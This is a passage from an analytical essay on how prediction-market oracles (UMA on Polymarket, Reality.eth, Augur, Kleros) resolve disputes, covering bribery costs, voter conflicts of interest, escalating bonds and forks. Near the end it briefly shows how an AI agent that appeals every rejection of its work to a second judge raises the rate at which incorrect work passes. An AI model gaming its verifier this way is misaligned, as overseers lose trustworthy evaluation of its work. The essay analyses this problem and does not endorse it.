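Buterin's preferred defence raises the amount of money a briber must have. Voters put down a large deposit, and those in the minority lose more of it the closer the vote is, up to all of it in a near tie. If being in the minority costs $100 instead of $10, the bribe has to exceed $110 per voter, and the briber needs more than $5,500 in total. The briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, but fewer people can afford to promise that much.

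Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If just under half of them vote "yes" and the rest vote "no", the correct answer, "no", wins and the briber pays as much as possible. But each voter would rather collect the bribe, and if too many vote "yes" to get it, "yes" wins. Buterin considers several schemes of this kind and concludes that none of them works yet.

The table omits the case where the other 100 votes are evenly split and one voter decides the result. That voter earns $10 either way, because voting "yes" makes "yes" win and cancels the bribe. Voting honestly then costs nothing, and it is the better choice if a false ruling would lower the value of the voter's tokens. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* notes that UMA relies on this effect on token value, and argues that even the basic vote may resist bribery somewhat, since others can offer counter-bribes. The effect mostly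 restrains large holders, because a small holder almost never decides a vote. Buterin himself accepts that such votes may work in practice, since Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived.

### How a Polymarket question reaches a vote

Most questions never reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructs the procedure from Polymarket's contracts and blockchain records.

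1. When Polymarket opens a question, its contract stores the rules and sends UMA a request for an answer. The request may exist long before anyone can know the answer.
2. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, which starts the challenge window. Kota gives its length as two hours to two days. If nobody disputes the answer, it becomes the ruling.
3. The first dispute does not cause a vote. It resets the question and creates a new request, so that someone can propose an answer again.
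4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders, who vote for 48 to 96 hours. They first submit sealed votes and then reveal them, and each token counts as one vote.
5. Once the ruling is final, the contracts pay out on "yes", "no" or an even split.

An answer of "too early" pays nobody and sends the question back for a new request. The reset after a first dispute spares voters from handling every careless or premature proposal. After this reset, the typical wait for a new proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the contract version.

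The contracts also let Polymarket's administrators pause a question, reset it, or settle it manually after a safety period. Nechepurenko warns that the existence of these functions does not show how often anyone has used them.

### What it would cost to corrupt the vote

According to Kota, UMA's security depends on a condition that buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than an attacker could make from false rulings. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* similarly states that, for a single market, the stake needed to control the vote must be at least as large as the potential gain.

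An attacker who corrupts a vote profits from contracts that everyone else considers worthless. Once the true answer is clearly "no", a "yes" contract may trade for 2 cents. An attacker could buy a million of them for $20,000 and collect $1 million after a false "yes" ruling. The number of contracts outstanding limits this profit, and it can be far smaller than a market's trading volume because the same contract can change hands many times. The $345 million in Dina's report on the Iran peace market therefore overstates what a corrupt vote could have taken.

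The cost of buying enough votes to decide an outcome depends on the token's price. In May 2026, a UMA token cost 51 cents and all tokens in circulation were worth about $46 million, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). An answer needs 65% of the votes to pass. Buying 65% of all tokens would cost about $30 million at that price, and more in practice because such large purchases would push the price up. But not all tokens are used to vote, so an attacker could win with fewer, and a large holder already has some of them.

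The attacker also keeps the tokens afterwards, so the attack costs only the fall in their value, plus any penalty or bribe. If a false ruling halved the token's price, an attacker with $30 million in tokens would lose $15 million. If the price barely fell, the attacker would lose very little.

No mechanism makes the token's value grow with the markets that depend on it. A given share of the votes now costs about one sixty-sixth of what it did in February 2021, when the token's price peaked at $33.77. Over the same period, Polymarket's markets have grown enormously. The same token secures all of them, so an attacker who controls the vote could profit from several false rulings and suffer the fall in the token's price only once. *SoK* warns of a spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next attack cheaper.

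The loss also falls on people who had no part in the attack. Suppose a holder with 10% of the tokens, worth $4.6 million, persuades others to support a false ruling and the price then halves. The holder loses $2.3 million, and the other token holders together lose $20.7 million. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* objects that this kind of penalty is unrelated to what the attacker gained in a particular market and does not compensate the traders who were cheated.

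### What the dispute record shows

Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes across 185,550 Polymarket questions. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* has a more recent count, up to the start of September 2026.

| Count | Proposals | Disputes | Disputes per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko (earlier cutoff) | 159,447 | 1,604 | 1.0 |
| *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.2 |

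If the two counts are comparable, proposals grew thirteenfold while disputes nearly tripled. The dispute rate fell, but the number of cases people had to judge kept rising. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Three oracles could each receive 100,000 proposals and have the same dispute rate of 1%, but differ in how many proposals are wrong. In the first, exactly the 1,000 disputed proposals are wrong, and the voters correct them all. In the second, 3,000 proposals are wrong and challengers notice only 1,000 of them, so 2,000 wrong rulings stand even if the voters make no mistakes. In the third, every proposal is right and all 1,000 challenges are mistaken.

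A disputed answer may still be right, or it may point in the right direction but have come too early, as in more than half of the disputed cases that *The Oracle Is Not Enough* collected. The dispute rate also falls whenever Polymarket adds many easy questions, such as the results of sports matches, even if the hard ones are resolved no better than before.

Comparing proposals with final rulings would not help much to measure accuracy, because UMA's vote defines the official answer. If voters wrongly overturn a correct proposal, it counts as an error. Measuring accuracy would require an independent audit of a random sample that includes undisputed questions, like the expert's check of 100 automated rulings described earlier. *Whether Is Not When* comes closest, dating 208 geopolitical events from web reports, but it chose clear-cut events and dropped those whose dates conflicted with the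 market, so its sample is very different from disputed markets.

### Who writes the rules that voters apply?

Voters apply the market's written rules, and Polymarket can add to those rules after trading begins. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, almost as many as there were disputes. Anyone can attach a comment to a question, but according to the contract's code, users should consider those from the question's creator.

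A clarification can apply to more than one request, because a reset creates a new request for the same question. In 1,426 (83%) of the 1,711 clarification-request pairs, the clarification came after the request but before the first proposal, so the proposer could read it before risking a bond. But the request dates from when the question opened, so traders may have bought contracts under the earlier wording.

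*Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* argues that bettors and voters end up working from different rules. Its example is a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by May 8. UMA's process had already reached "yes" when Polymarket issued an update stressing that news reports had not directly authenticated the note. According to the essay, this amounted to a new rule. Polymarket's documentation says that added context should not change a question's fundamental intent, but anyone judging whether it did would have to know what the intent was.

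Voters have good reason to follow a clarification even if they disagree with it, because they can expect everyone else to follow it. A market with about $12 million in contracts on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how strong this effect can be. Devor reports that Trump told journalists he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed a conversation. On March 29, a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, the chat service where UMA's voters debate. The market's odds of "yes" reached 96.5%, with no new reports of a conversation. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting". Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "no".

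The expected ruling reversed twice, and neither reversal seems to have come from new evidence about the event. Sealed ballots could not prevent this, because voters could still announce their votes elsewhere.

### A captured vote and an ambiguous question

A disputed ruling can go wrong because of how people voted or because of how the question was worded, and these problems need different remedies. The March 2025 market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States is the clearer example of a voting problem. It drew about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to the deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* reports that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement when someone proposed "yes". A challenger disputed the proposal, but the oracle upheld it.

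*SoK* offers an explanation based on the coordination game. If large holders visibly commit to a wrong answer early in the vote, others may be afraid to vote for the truth because they expect to lose part of their stake. The paper gives the Ukraine market as an example. If this is right, attackers don't need to bribe anyone, and most of the voters who support the false answer can do so without believing it or having bet on it. Neither paper shows that the large holders acted together or held contracts in the market, so deliberate capture is likely but not proven.

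In 2026, an $85 million Polymarket market concerned a sale of bitcoin in May by Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of it. The Defiant describes a dispute over whether the market's wording required only that the sale take place in May or also that the company disclose it that month. Traders who objected said that Polymarket changed the rules while the market was in dispute. In June, 98.6% of the votes went to "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

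One trader, who said he had lost $500,000, complained that UMA's voters would have been "forced to ratify" the outcome even if they had found it ridiculous, because Polymarket had written it into the rules. If he is right, the vote did little to settle which reading of the original wording was better. The near-unanimous result shows only that voters knew which answer to expect from one another.

Concentrated voting power probably did not decide this case. Even if a few large wallets cast half of the votes, all for "no", about 97% of the remaining votes must also have been for "no". Some of the other voters may have been following the large wallets, but they could also read the new rules themselves.

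A more expensive token would have made the Ukraine vote harder to capture, but it would not have clarified the Strategy question. Polymarket needed to do that before trading began by saying whether a sale had to be public to count.

Polymarket does not always accept UMA's answer. In 2024, DL News reported, it publicly rejected a vote that had found too little evidence that Barron Trump was involved in creating a digital token called DJT. Devor mentions that Polymarket once refunded traders after disagreeing with a vote. Such a refund helps traders who lost, but it also means that the platform can choose to act as a judge above UMA's voters, who are the judges of last resort.

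### Voters with money on the outcome

In May 2026, several newspapers used public blockchain records to check who votes. The Wall Street Journal's analysis, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), drew the most attention. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises its findings. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, and in most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

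Devor's analysis for Barron's, another financial newspaper, found conflicts of interest more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had decided over four months, 36 included voters with active bets on the question, and all of these voters voted the way they had bet. Chance alone does not explain the gap between 36 in 50 and one in five, since the sample puts the true share between about 58% and 83%. The two analyses may have linked wallets to bets differently. They may also have counted different cases, because many disputes end before a vote and those that reach one probably attract more interest.

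Voters always sided with their bets, but the bets may not have caused the votes, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "no" will both bet on "no" and vote for it. Better evidence would come from voters who changed their bets during a dispute, or from comparing voters with and without bets on the same question.

Polymarket replied to Devor that voters lose part of their stake for incorrect votes, which deters them from voting "against a verifiable outcome", whatever bets they hold. This is slightly inaccurate, because voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, so the penalty deters incorrect votes only if voters expect the majority to be right. A large enough bet can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose a voter holds contracts that would be worth $20,000 after a "yes" ruling, and voting with the losing side would leave the voter $1,000 worse off than voting with the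 winners. If "no" would otherwise be certain to win, voting "yes" is profitable if it raises the chance of a "yes" ruling by more than five percentage points. Few small voters have that much influence, but a voter with a tenth of the votes might.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". This could well be correct if he means that subtracting those votes would have left each result the same. But in a coordination game, a vote can also influence how others vote. When the large voter announced a "yes" in the Trump–Xi market, the odds moved long before anyone counted the votes.

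A few wallets hold much of this influence. Nine wallets cast roughly half of all UMA votes on Polymarket questions over three years, according to a Bloomberg analysis quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. They had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". They may decide the outcomes, or they may be good at finding the right answer or predicting how others will vote. In any case, with half of the votes, they can block any answer by voting together, and they need only another 15% of the votes to reach the 65% threshold. By *SoK*'s count, the 13 largest wallets could pass an answer on their own.

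A ban on judging one's own bets would be hard to enforce, because anonymous voters can easily bet from a separate wallet. A well-known UMA voter called Scout, who admitted to regularly voting on contracts he held, told the Journal that the choice is between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest". His own bets gave him a reason to say this, but people who follow a question closely enough to judge it well are often the ones who bet on it.

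Kalshi avoids anonymous voters by deciding disputes itself. Its users have to trust the company, but its staff are identifiable and answerable to an American regulator. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

### What has changed by December 2026

The main reform so far limits who may propose an answer. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that UMA's token holders approved the change on August 6, 2025. Under the new contract, only proposers on an approved list can submit answers to Polymarket questions. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* reports that the list has about 37 addresses, which belong to proposers with a good record and to employees of Polymarket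 and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Other users can ask someone on the list to propose an answer, and anyone can still dispute one.

UMA justified the change by pointing to the harm done by avoidable disputes. Newcomers kept proposing answers too early despite warnings, and lost their bonds. The resulting disputes delayed resolutions and took up the time of hundreds of voters. UMA maintained that wrong proposals do not lead to wrong rulings, because someone disputes them. Critics replied that the list centralises the system and that clearer market rules might prevent disputes better.

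The fall in the dispute rate is consistent with the list working, but Polymarket also added many questions over this period, and no study has separated the two effects. The list may also have made the dispute rate a worse guide to accuracy. Disputes could fall because proposers are more careful and make fewer errors, or because challengers trust the approved proposers and check less, which could let more errors through. The contract also allows the restriction to be turned on or off for each request, so Nechepurenko cautions against assuming that it applied to all of them.

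An experienced proposer might have waited before answering "yes" in the Ukraine market, and the question would then not have reached the voters so early. But once a question reaches them, the same token holders vote with the same weights as before.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in 2026 and said improvements were coming. Its newer platform for American users does not use UMA, but most of the company's trading is on the international platform, which does. The two-dispute route was still in use there in early December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported on December 6 that a market about bitcoin wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor, had gone to final review after challengers disputed two "yes" proposals.

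## How do escalating bonds, appeals and forks discipline a judge?

UMA's token holders vote once on a disputed Polymarket question, and traders can appeal only to Polymarket. Three other blockchain systems let people contest an answer several times, at a rising price. In Reality.eth, the two sides post ever larger bonds until one gives up or someone calls in an outside judge. Augur also uses growing bonds, but its last step is a fork, which splits the system's token into rival versions. Kleros sends each appeal to a larger panel of jurors. In all three, people decide whether to contest an answer by predicting how the last step would turn out.

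### Reality.eth: doubling bonds

Under the procedure in Reality.eth's *White paper*, someone posts a question, sets a challenge window and names an arbitrator as the last-resort judge. Anyone can answer by posting a bond, and the answer becomes final when the window closes. Until then, anyone can give a different answer, or repeat an earlier one, by posting at least double the last bond, which restarts the window. Anyone can also pay the arbitrator's fee, which freezes the question until the arbitrator rules.

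The white paper gives an example in which the right answer is A and the person who asked offers a reward of 100.

| Person | Answer | Bond | Who ends up with the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | 1 | Alice |
| Bob | B | 2 | Alice |
| Alice | A | 4 | Alice |
| Bob | B | 8 | Charlie |
| Charlie | A | 16 | Charlie |
| Dave | B | 32 | Charlie |
| Charlie | A | 64 | Charlie |

Charlie also collects the reward, but he pays Alice 4, the size of her last bond, because she gave the right answer before him. Overall, Charlie gains 136 and Alice gains 6, while Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32.

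The people who were wrong pay for the correction, but the bonds don't establish what is true. Reality.eth acknowledges that it leaves that to the arbitrator, and that people who post bonds are ultimately betting on the arbitrator's ruling. Kleros can be the arbitrator. George's *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* (Realitio is Reality.eth's older name) explains that Kleros then skips its own appeals and draws one large panel, of 500 jurors when he wrote, whose ruling is final.

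### Augur: dispute rounds and a fork

Augur is a prediction market with its own oracle. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), in *Augur*, describe its second version. Whoever creates a market names a reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to report the outcome, with a stake in Augur's token, REP, behind the report. Holders of REP can then dispute the report by staking tokens on another outcome. To succeed, the new stake must reach

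*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is the total stake on all outcomes so far and *S* is the stake already on the outcome that the challengers support.

If the reporter staked 1 token, the challengers need to stake 2. To restore the original outcome, its supporters need to stake 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 more. The challengers then need 6 more, and each later bond is double the one before. After every successful dispute, the leading outcome has twice as much stake behind it as all the others combined.

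This ratio fixes the challengers' return. When an outcome becomes final, Augur destroys 20% of the losing stake and divides the rest among the winners. If the losers staked 100 and the winners 200, the winners share 80, a return of 40%.

Small disputes can move quickly from one round to the next. Once a bond exceeds 0.02% of all REP, the next round waits for the start of a new weekly period, which gives people time to raise money. A bond of 2.5% of all REP triggers a fork. Even a dispute that starts from the smallest permitted stake, 0.35 REP, reaches that threshold in at most 20 rounds.

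A fork creates a separate version of REP for each possible outcome, including "invalid". Holders have up to 60 days to exchange their tokens for one version, and they cannot reverse the exchange. Tokens already staked on an outcome in the dispute can only go to that outcome's version. The market pays out according to the version that receives the most tokens, with no further appeal. During the fork, no other unresolved market on Augur can settle. Holders who miss the deadline keep their old tokens, which Peterson and colleagues expect to become worthless.

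### Kleros: random juries and larger panels

Kleros works as a court for blockchain contracts. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes a design in which people who want to serve as jurors stake a token called PNK in a court that suits their skills, such as one for video production. Software draws the jurors at random, with better odds for larger stakes. The jurors study the evidence and vote. Those who vote against the eventual ruling lose part of their stake, which goes to the other jurors along with the fees.

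A party who dislikes the ruling can appeal. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so a case that starts with 3 jurors goes to 7, then 15, 31 and 63. At $10 per juror, those appeals would cost $70, $150, $310 and $630. Once the panels reach a certain size, the case moves up to a broader court, and eventually to the General Court, where every juror has a stake.

Kleros pays the jurors in every round according to the result of the last appeal. A juror who expects an appeal should therefore predict what a later panel will decide, even if everyone else on the current panel disagrees. Suppose seven jurors each earn a $10 fee and risk $20, and six of them are about to approve a false claim.

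| The seventh juror's vote | Ruling stands | Appeal reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| With the other six | +$10 | −$20 |
| Against them | −$20 | +$190 |

The $190 is the sum of all seven fees and the six lost stakes. Dissent is the better choice if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in eight. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. UMA's voters have no such incentive, because no later panel can reverse their vote.

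### When does a challenge pay?

Suppose that someone has posted a wrong answer with a bond of 100, and that a challenger who knows it is wrong can post 200. The dispute then goes to a last-resort judge who rules correctly with probability *q*. (In this section, *q* has only this meaning.) The challenger wins 100 if the judge is right and loses 200 if the judge is wrong, for an average gain of

100*q* − 200(1 − *q*) = 300*q* − 200.

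The challenger's average gain is positive only if *q* is above 2/3. At a *q* of 0.9, the challenger gains 70 on average, and at 0.6 the challenger loses 20. The evidence against the answer can be equally strong in both cases. Only the challenger's trust in the judge differs, so an accurate judge whom people distrust will attract as few challenges as a bad one.

The threshold follows from the rule that each bond must be double the last. *q* would have to exceed 3/4 if each bond had to be triple the last, and 1/2 if the bonds only had to be equal. In Augur, the system destroys a fifth of the losing stake, so the challenger wins only 80 and the threshold is about 71%.

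Bets on the question also change the calculation. If the challenger holds contracts that are worth an extra 100 if the ruling is correct, the threshold falls to 50%. But people with bets on the wrong answer have a similar reason to defend it. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the error.

### How doubt about the last judge spreads backwards

Extra rounds of bonds do not make up for a weak judge. Suppose someone posts a bond of 100 on a wrong answer and a challenger posts 200 against it. The answerer can reply with 400 and the challenger with 800, after which the judge rules free of charge. The answerer then has 500 at stake and the challenger has 1,000.

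Both sides can work out their choices by reasoning backward from the last bond. Before posting the 800, the challenger can give up and lose 200. Posting it yields 500*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than losing 200 if *q* is above 53%. One step earlier, the wrong side can give up and lose 100. If it expects the challenger to post the 800, posting the 400 is better than giving up only if *q* is below 73%. The challenger can work this out before posting its first bond of 200.

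| Judge's accuracy (*q*) | Would the wrong side post 400? | Would the challenger then post 800? | Challenger's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No | Yes | +100 |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | +50 |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | −100 |
| 0.5 | Yes | No | −200 |

If the judge is right 90% of the time, the wrong side gives up at once and the judge never has to rule. At 60%, no challenger motivated by money posts even the first bond of 200, so the wrong answer stands on a bond of 100 and nobody posts the larger bonds that might have corrected it. The judge must still be right more than 2/3 of the time for a challenge to be worth starting, because the challenger risks twice as much as the other side.

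At a *q* of 0.6, correct answers are safe too, since a false challenge would win only 40% of the time. Whenever *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the first answer stands whether it is right or wrong, so the procedure rewards whoever answers first. Such a system would have very few disputes, which an observer might mistake for a sign of accuracy.

The same doubt affects jurors in the early rounds of Kleros. If there is a 20% chance that someone appeals and the final panel is right 90% of the time, a false ruling has an 18% chance of reversal, and the lone juror in the example does better to dissent. If the final panel is right only 60% of the time, the chance of reversal falls to 12%, and the juror does better to join the majority. The real chance would be even lower, because fewer people would pay to appeal to a less reliable panel.

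### How fees move the threshold

Lesaege and colleagues describe two ways to charge for an appeal. Either the person who appeals pays the fee and gets nothing back, or both sides deposit the fee and the winner gets a refund. For the first example, with bonds of 100 and 200, the two rules give the following minimum values of *q*.

| Fee | Challenger pays, no refund | Loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
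| 25 | 75% | 69% |
| 50 | 83% | 71% |
| 100 | Never worthwhile | 75% |

If the fee is not refundable, a challenger can lose money by disputing a small wrong answer, even with a perfect judge. Making the loser pay the fee does much less harm.

In Reality.eth, whoever calls the arbitrator pays a nonrefundable fee, but collects the bond behind the current answer if the arbitrator rejects it. With a fee of *F* and a bond of *B*, the average gain is *qB* − *F*. Polkamarkets' *Arbitration with Kleros Court* gives a fee of 0.496 ether, Ethereum's currency, for taking a market question to Kleros. With a *q* of 0.9, that fee is worth paying only if the bond exceeds 0.55 ether. When the bond is smaller, George advises raising it first, until the other side either gives up or posts enough to cover the fee.

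### An escalation game without a judge

Some questions can be settled without a last-resort judge. *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* describes a system in which anyone who reports a price must also offer to buy and sell at that price. In its example, ether trades at $3,000, but a manipulator reports $1,500 and deposits 0.1 ether and $150. A challenger buys the 0.1 ether, worth $300, for $150 and gains $150 whatever price the oracle eventually reports. The challenger must then report a new price with a larger deposit, so others can profit in the same way if that price is also wrong.

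This works because ether has a value outside the oracle. A contract on whether Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal has no such value, so a challenger who knows the truth can profit from it only if a judge recognises it.

### What a fork adds

When a false ruling lowers the price of UMA's token, honest voters lose along with the attackers. A fork separates the two groups. Suppose all REP is worth $10 million, and honest holders move 40% of it to the true version. To win, an attacker has to move slightly more than that to the false version, or about $4 million in tokens. REP earns its holders a share of trading fees, and Peterson and colleagues assume that nobody will trade on an oracle known to have given a false result. On that assumption, the false version becomes worthless and the attacker loses the $4 million, while honest holders keep tokens that traders still want. The attack is profitable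 only if it takes more than $4 million from open bets.

In general, an attack is unprofitable if

total bets at risk < *s* × total value of the token,

where *s* is the share of tokens that honest holders move to the true version. If *s* is above one half, the attacker cannot win at any price, because too few tokens remain.

Peterson and colleagues assume that *s* is about one half, and that outside bets settled by Augur's rulings amount to at most half of the bets on Augur itself. The bets at risk are then at most 1.5 times those on Augur, so the token must be worth at least three times the bets on Augur. The system aims for five times to leave a margin. It raises its trading fees when the token's value is too low and lowers them when the value is higher than necessary.

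No fee can guarantee that value. Fortune (2018) put the total value of REP at $377.3 million in July of that year, enough to secure about $126 million in bets under the threefold rule. By June 2026 it had fallen to $9.04 million (Sanders, 2026, *Augur (REP) 1-Day Volume Hits $707.33*), enough to secure about $3 million. Even that lower limit holds only if the community is attentive. If honest holders moved only 10% of the tokens in time, the fork would protect about $0.9 million in bets, including outside bets.

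Forks also protect some users better than others. Traders who have not yet placed a bet can avoid the false version. But Augur moves all unresolved markets to the winning version, even if it is the false one, so a fork protects traders with open bets only by making an attack more expensive. Lesaege and colleagues suggest that the parties to an existing contract could switch to another version of Kleros if they all agree, but a party who gains from the false ruling would presumably refuse.

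Augur's supporters have recently tested the procedure in public. The Defiant reported in October 2025 that the developer Micah Zoltu, a co-author of the Augur paper, had won support for a deliberate fork. Zoltu wanted to reduce REP's holders to "the set of people who are actually paying attention". The plan allowed 12 to 20 weeks for the disputes and two months for holders to move their tokens. In 2026 the fork was under way, over a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article. Because supporters planned this fork, it mainly tests whether holders notice and move their tokens in time, and is weaker evidence of how Augur would withstand an attacker with large bets.

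Augur's developers have also proposed a stronger kind of fork. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a design that creates new tokens after a fork and auctions them, so an attacker would have to buy a dominant share twice.

### Forks over ambiguous questions

A fork works best when one version is obviously false. Peterson and colleagues describe a case where neither would be. In 2006, the betting site TradeSports offered a market on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did, and news media worldwide reported it, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met. On Augur, some holders might have followed the contract's wording and others its evident intention, and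 both versions of the token could have kept some value. A fork is secure because an attacker expects a loss, and that expected loss would then be smaller.

Augur partly handles unclear questions with an "invalid" outcome, which pays all sides equally. Market creators also post a bond that they lose if their question turns out to be invalid, so they have a reason to word it clearly.

Kleros handles many subjective disputes, so Lesaege and colleagues propose a fork that people can decline. Each token holder would vote on the case and state how much support a minority version would need before they would join it. Someone who sees an honest disagreement could stay with the majority however much support the minority version had, while someone who sees an attack could leave even with a small group. In 2021 this was only a proposal, although nothing prevented users from copying the system and informally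 agreeing to use the copy.

### Bets that use an oracle for free

Anyone can set up a market elsewhere and settle it by Augur's published rulings. Peterson and colleagues call such markets parasitic. These markets can charge lower fees because they pay nothing to the people who keep Augur's rulings honest. They also increase what an attacker could gain from a false ruling.

If Augur holds $3 million in bets and parasitic markets hold another $3 million, the token has to be worth $12 million instead of $6 million for the same protection, with *s* again at one half. Augur's software cannot detect the shortfall, because private bets leave no record on the blockchain. If traders also leave for the cheaper markets, Augur earns less in fees and the token loses value while Augur has more bets to protect.

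Peterson and colleagues suspect that this problem may have no solution, even for oracles run by a single company. As of 2019, they had seen no significant parasitic betting on Augur's rulings. But they conclude that nobody can be certain a public oracle is secure against a profit-seeking attacker, because the possible profit is unknown.

### Do growing bonds favour the rich?

After ten doublings, a bond of 100 becomes 102,400, so a rich person with a false answer might win simply because nobody on the other side can afford to continue. In *Bonds and Slashing*, the market operator True Markets at first required no bond for taking a dispute to its final vote, partly because large bonds might discourage valuable disputes. But it allowed only wallets with at least 250,000 of its tokens to file such a dispute, which also excludes small holders.

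All three designs let other people help fund a dispute. In the Reality.eth example, Alice gave the right answer and backed it with bonds of 1 and 4, and Charlie then backed it with bonds of 16 and 64. The payment he owed her is meant to reward people who have information but little capital. Augur lets any number of people contribute to a bond. In Kleros, outsiders can pay for a party's appeal and share the other side's stake if that party wins.

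Outsiders fund an appeal only when they expect to profit. Suppose a Kleros appeal costs 100 in juror fees and each side must add a stake of 100. The winning side's backers gain 100, and the losing side's lose 200. Like the challenger in the first example, backers therefore need to be more than 2/3 confident that the panel will rule for their side. If everyone expects the panel to recognise a falsehood, only the honest side finds backers, and it wins by default without a hearing. If everyone gives one side a 60% chance of winning, neither side finds backers. Lesaege and colleagues concede that crowdfunding does not completely solve the problem, and suggest adding an insurance fund for appeal fees.

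A rich attacker who is willing to lose money can still outspend everyone else for a while. But every additional bond increases what honest backers can win, provided the last-resort judge is reliable.

### How much delay can an attacker buy?

Every new answer in Reality.eth restarts the waiting period, so one person can delay the result by alternating between the wrong answer and the right one. If they finish with the right answer and nobody else takes part, they get all their bonds back. Because the required bond doubles each time, a first bond of $1 leads to a last bond of about $1,000 after ten restarts and about $1 million after twenty. A high minimum for the first bond therefore prevents more delay than the first few doublings do.

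Kleros makes delay more expensive because the jurors keep their fees. In the earlier example, four appeals cost $1,160. Lesaege and colleagues argue that fees rise too fast for anyone to keep appealing for long, and that a limit on panel size eventually ends the appeals. They accept that they cannot stop someone willing to pay for a delay.

A fork in Augur stops all other markets from settling for up to 60 days. At the token's value in June 2026, the bond that triggers a fork was worth about $226,000, and someone who paid for both sides of the dispute would tie up about $450,000. They would lose the third of that staked on the losing side, but the 40% reward on the rest would make up for most of it. If the truth won, their net loss would be about $30,000. Peterson and colleagues defend the slow pace of the later rounds because it gives honest holders time to raise money for the next bond.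 They expect forks to be rare, since the threat of one should settle most disputes.

Rare long disputes can dominate the cost of such a system. A reply in the discussion of *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* shows that when bonds double each round and the cost of a round is proportional to its bond, the expected total cost is finite only if each round has a better than 50% chance of ending the dispute. At 60%, the expected total is five times the cost of the first round. At exactly 50%, disputes still last only two rounds on average, but the expected cost is infinite. The proposal therefore caps the size of the bonds but still allows further disputes.

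### Can an appeal repeat the first panel's error?

A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a mistake that most jurors share. The table shows how often a majority is right if jurors judge independently.

| Each juror is right | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% | 21% |

If the available evidence misleads most people, every appeal makes the error more certain.

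Lesaege and colleagues have two replies. Larger panels represent the whole community of jurors better and are harder to bribe, and an appeal can move to a court with a broader group of jurors. Those jurors may know less about the subject, so under the General Court's policy they should uphold the lower court's ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of bribery or another attack. This protects specialist rulings from uninformed reversals, but specialists' honest mistakes will usually survive too, so the appeals protect better against corrupted panels than against mistaken ones.

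A challenger should therefore not use the appeal panel's overall accuracy as *q*. Suppose that jurors are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of cases and 40% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. A panel of seven is then right in 90% of all cases. But it is right in only 69% of the cases that a panel of three gets wrong, because about 41% of those have misleading evidence. That is barely above the 2/3 that a challenger needs in the first example, and a fee of 50 would make the challenge unprofitable even if the loser paid it.

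## Who has reason to look for wrong rulings?

Bonds, appeals and forks correct a ruling only if someone contests it. An agent has a reason to complain when the judge rejects its correct work, but not when the judge accepts its incorrect work. Traders who lose money when a market wrongly resolves to "yes" can dispute the ruling, but in training nobody loses from a false positive, so a third party has to find it.

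If only the agent can appeal, rulings may get worse. Suppose a judge has a ρ− of 10% and a ρ+ of 20%, so *J* is 0.7. The agent appeals every rejection to a second judge who has the same error rates and errs independently. ρ− falls to 1%, because correct work now fails only if both judges reject it. But incorrect work also gets two chances to pass, so ρ+ rises to 36% and *J* falls to 0.63.

### The verifier's dilemma

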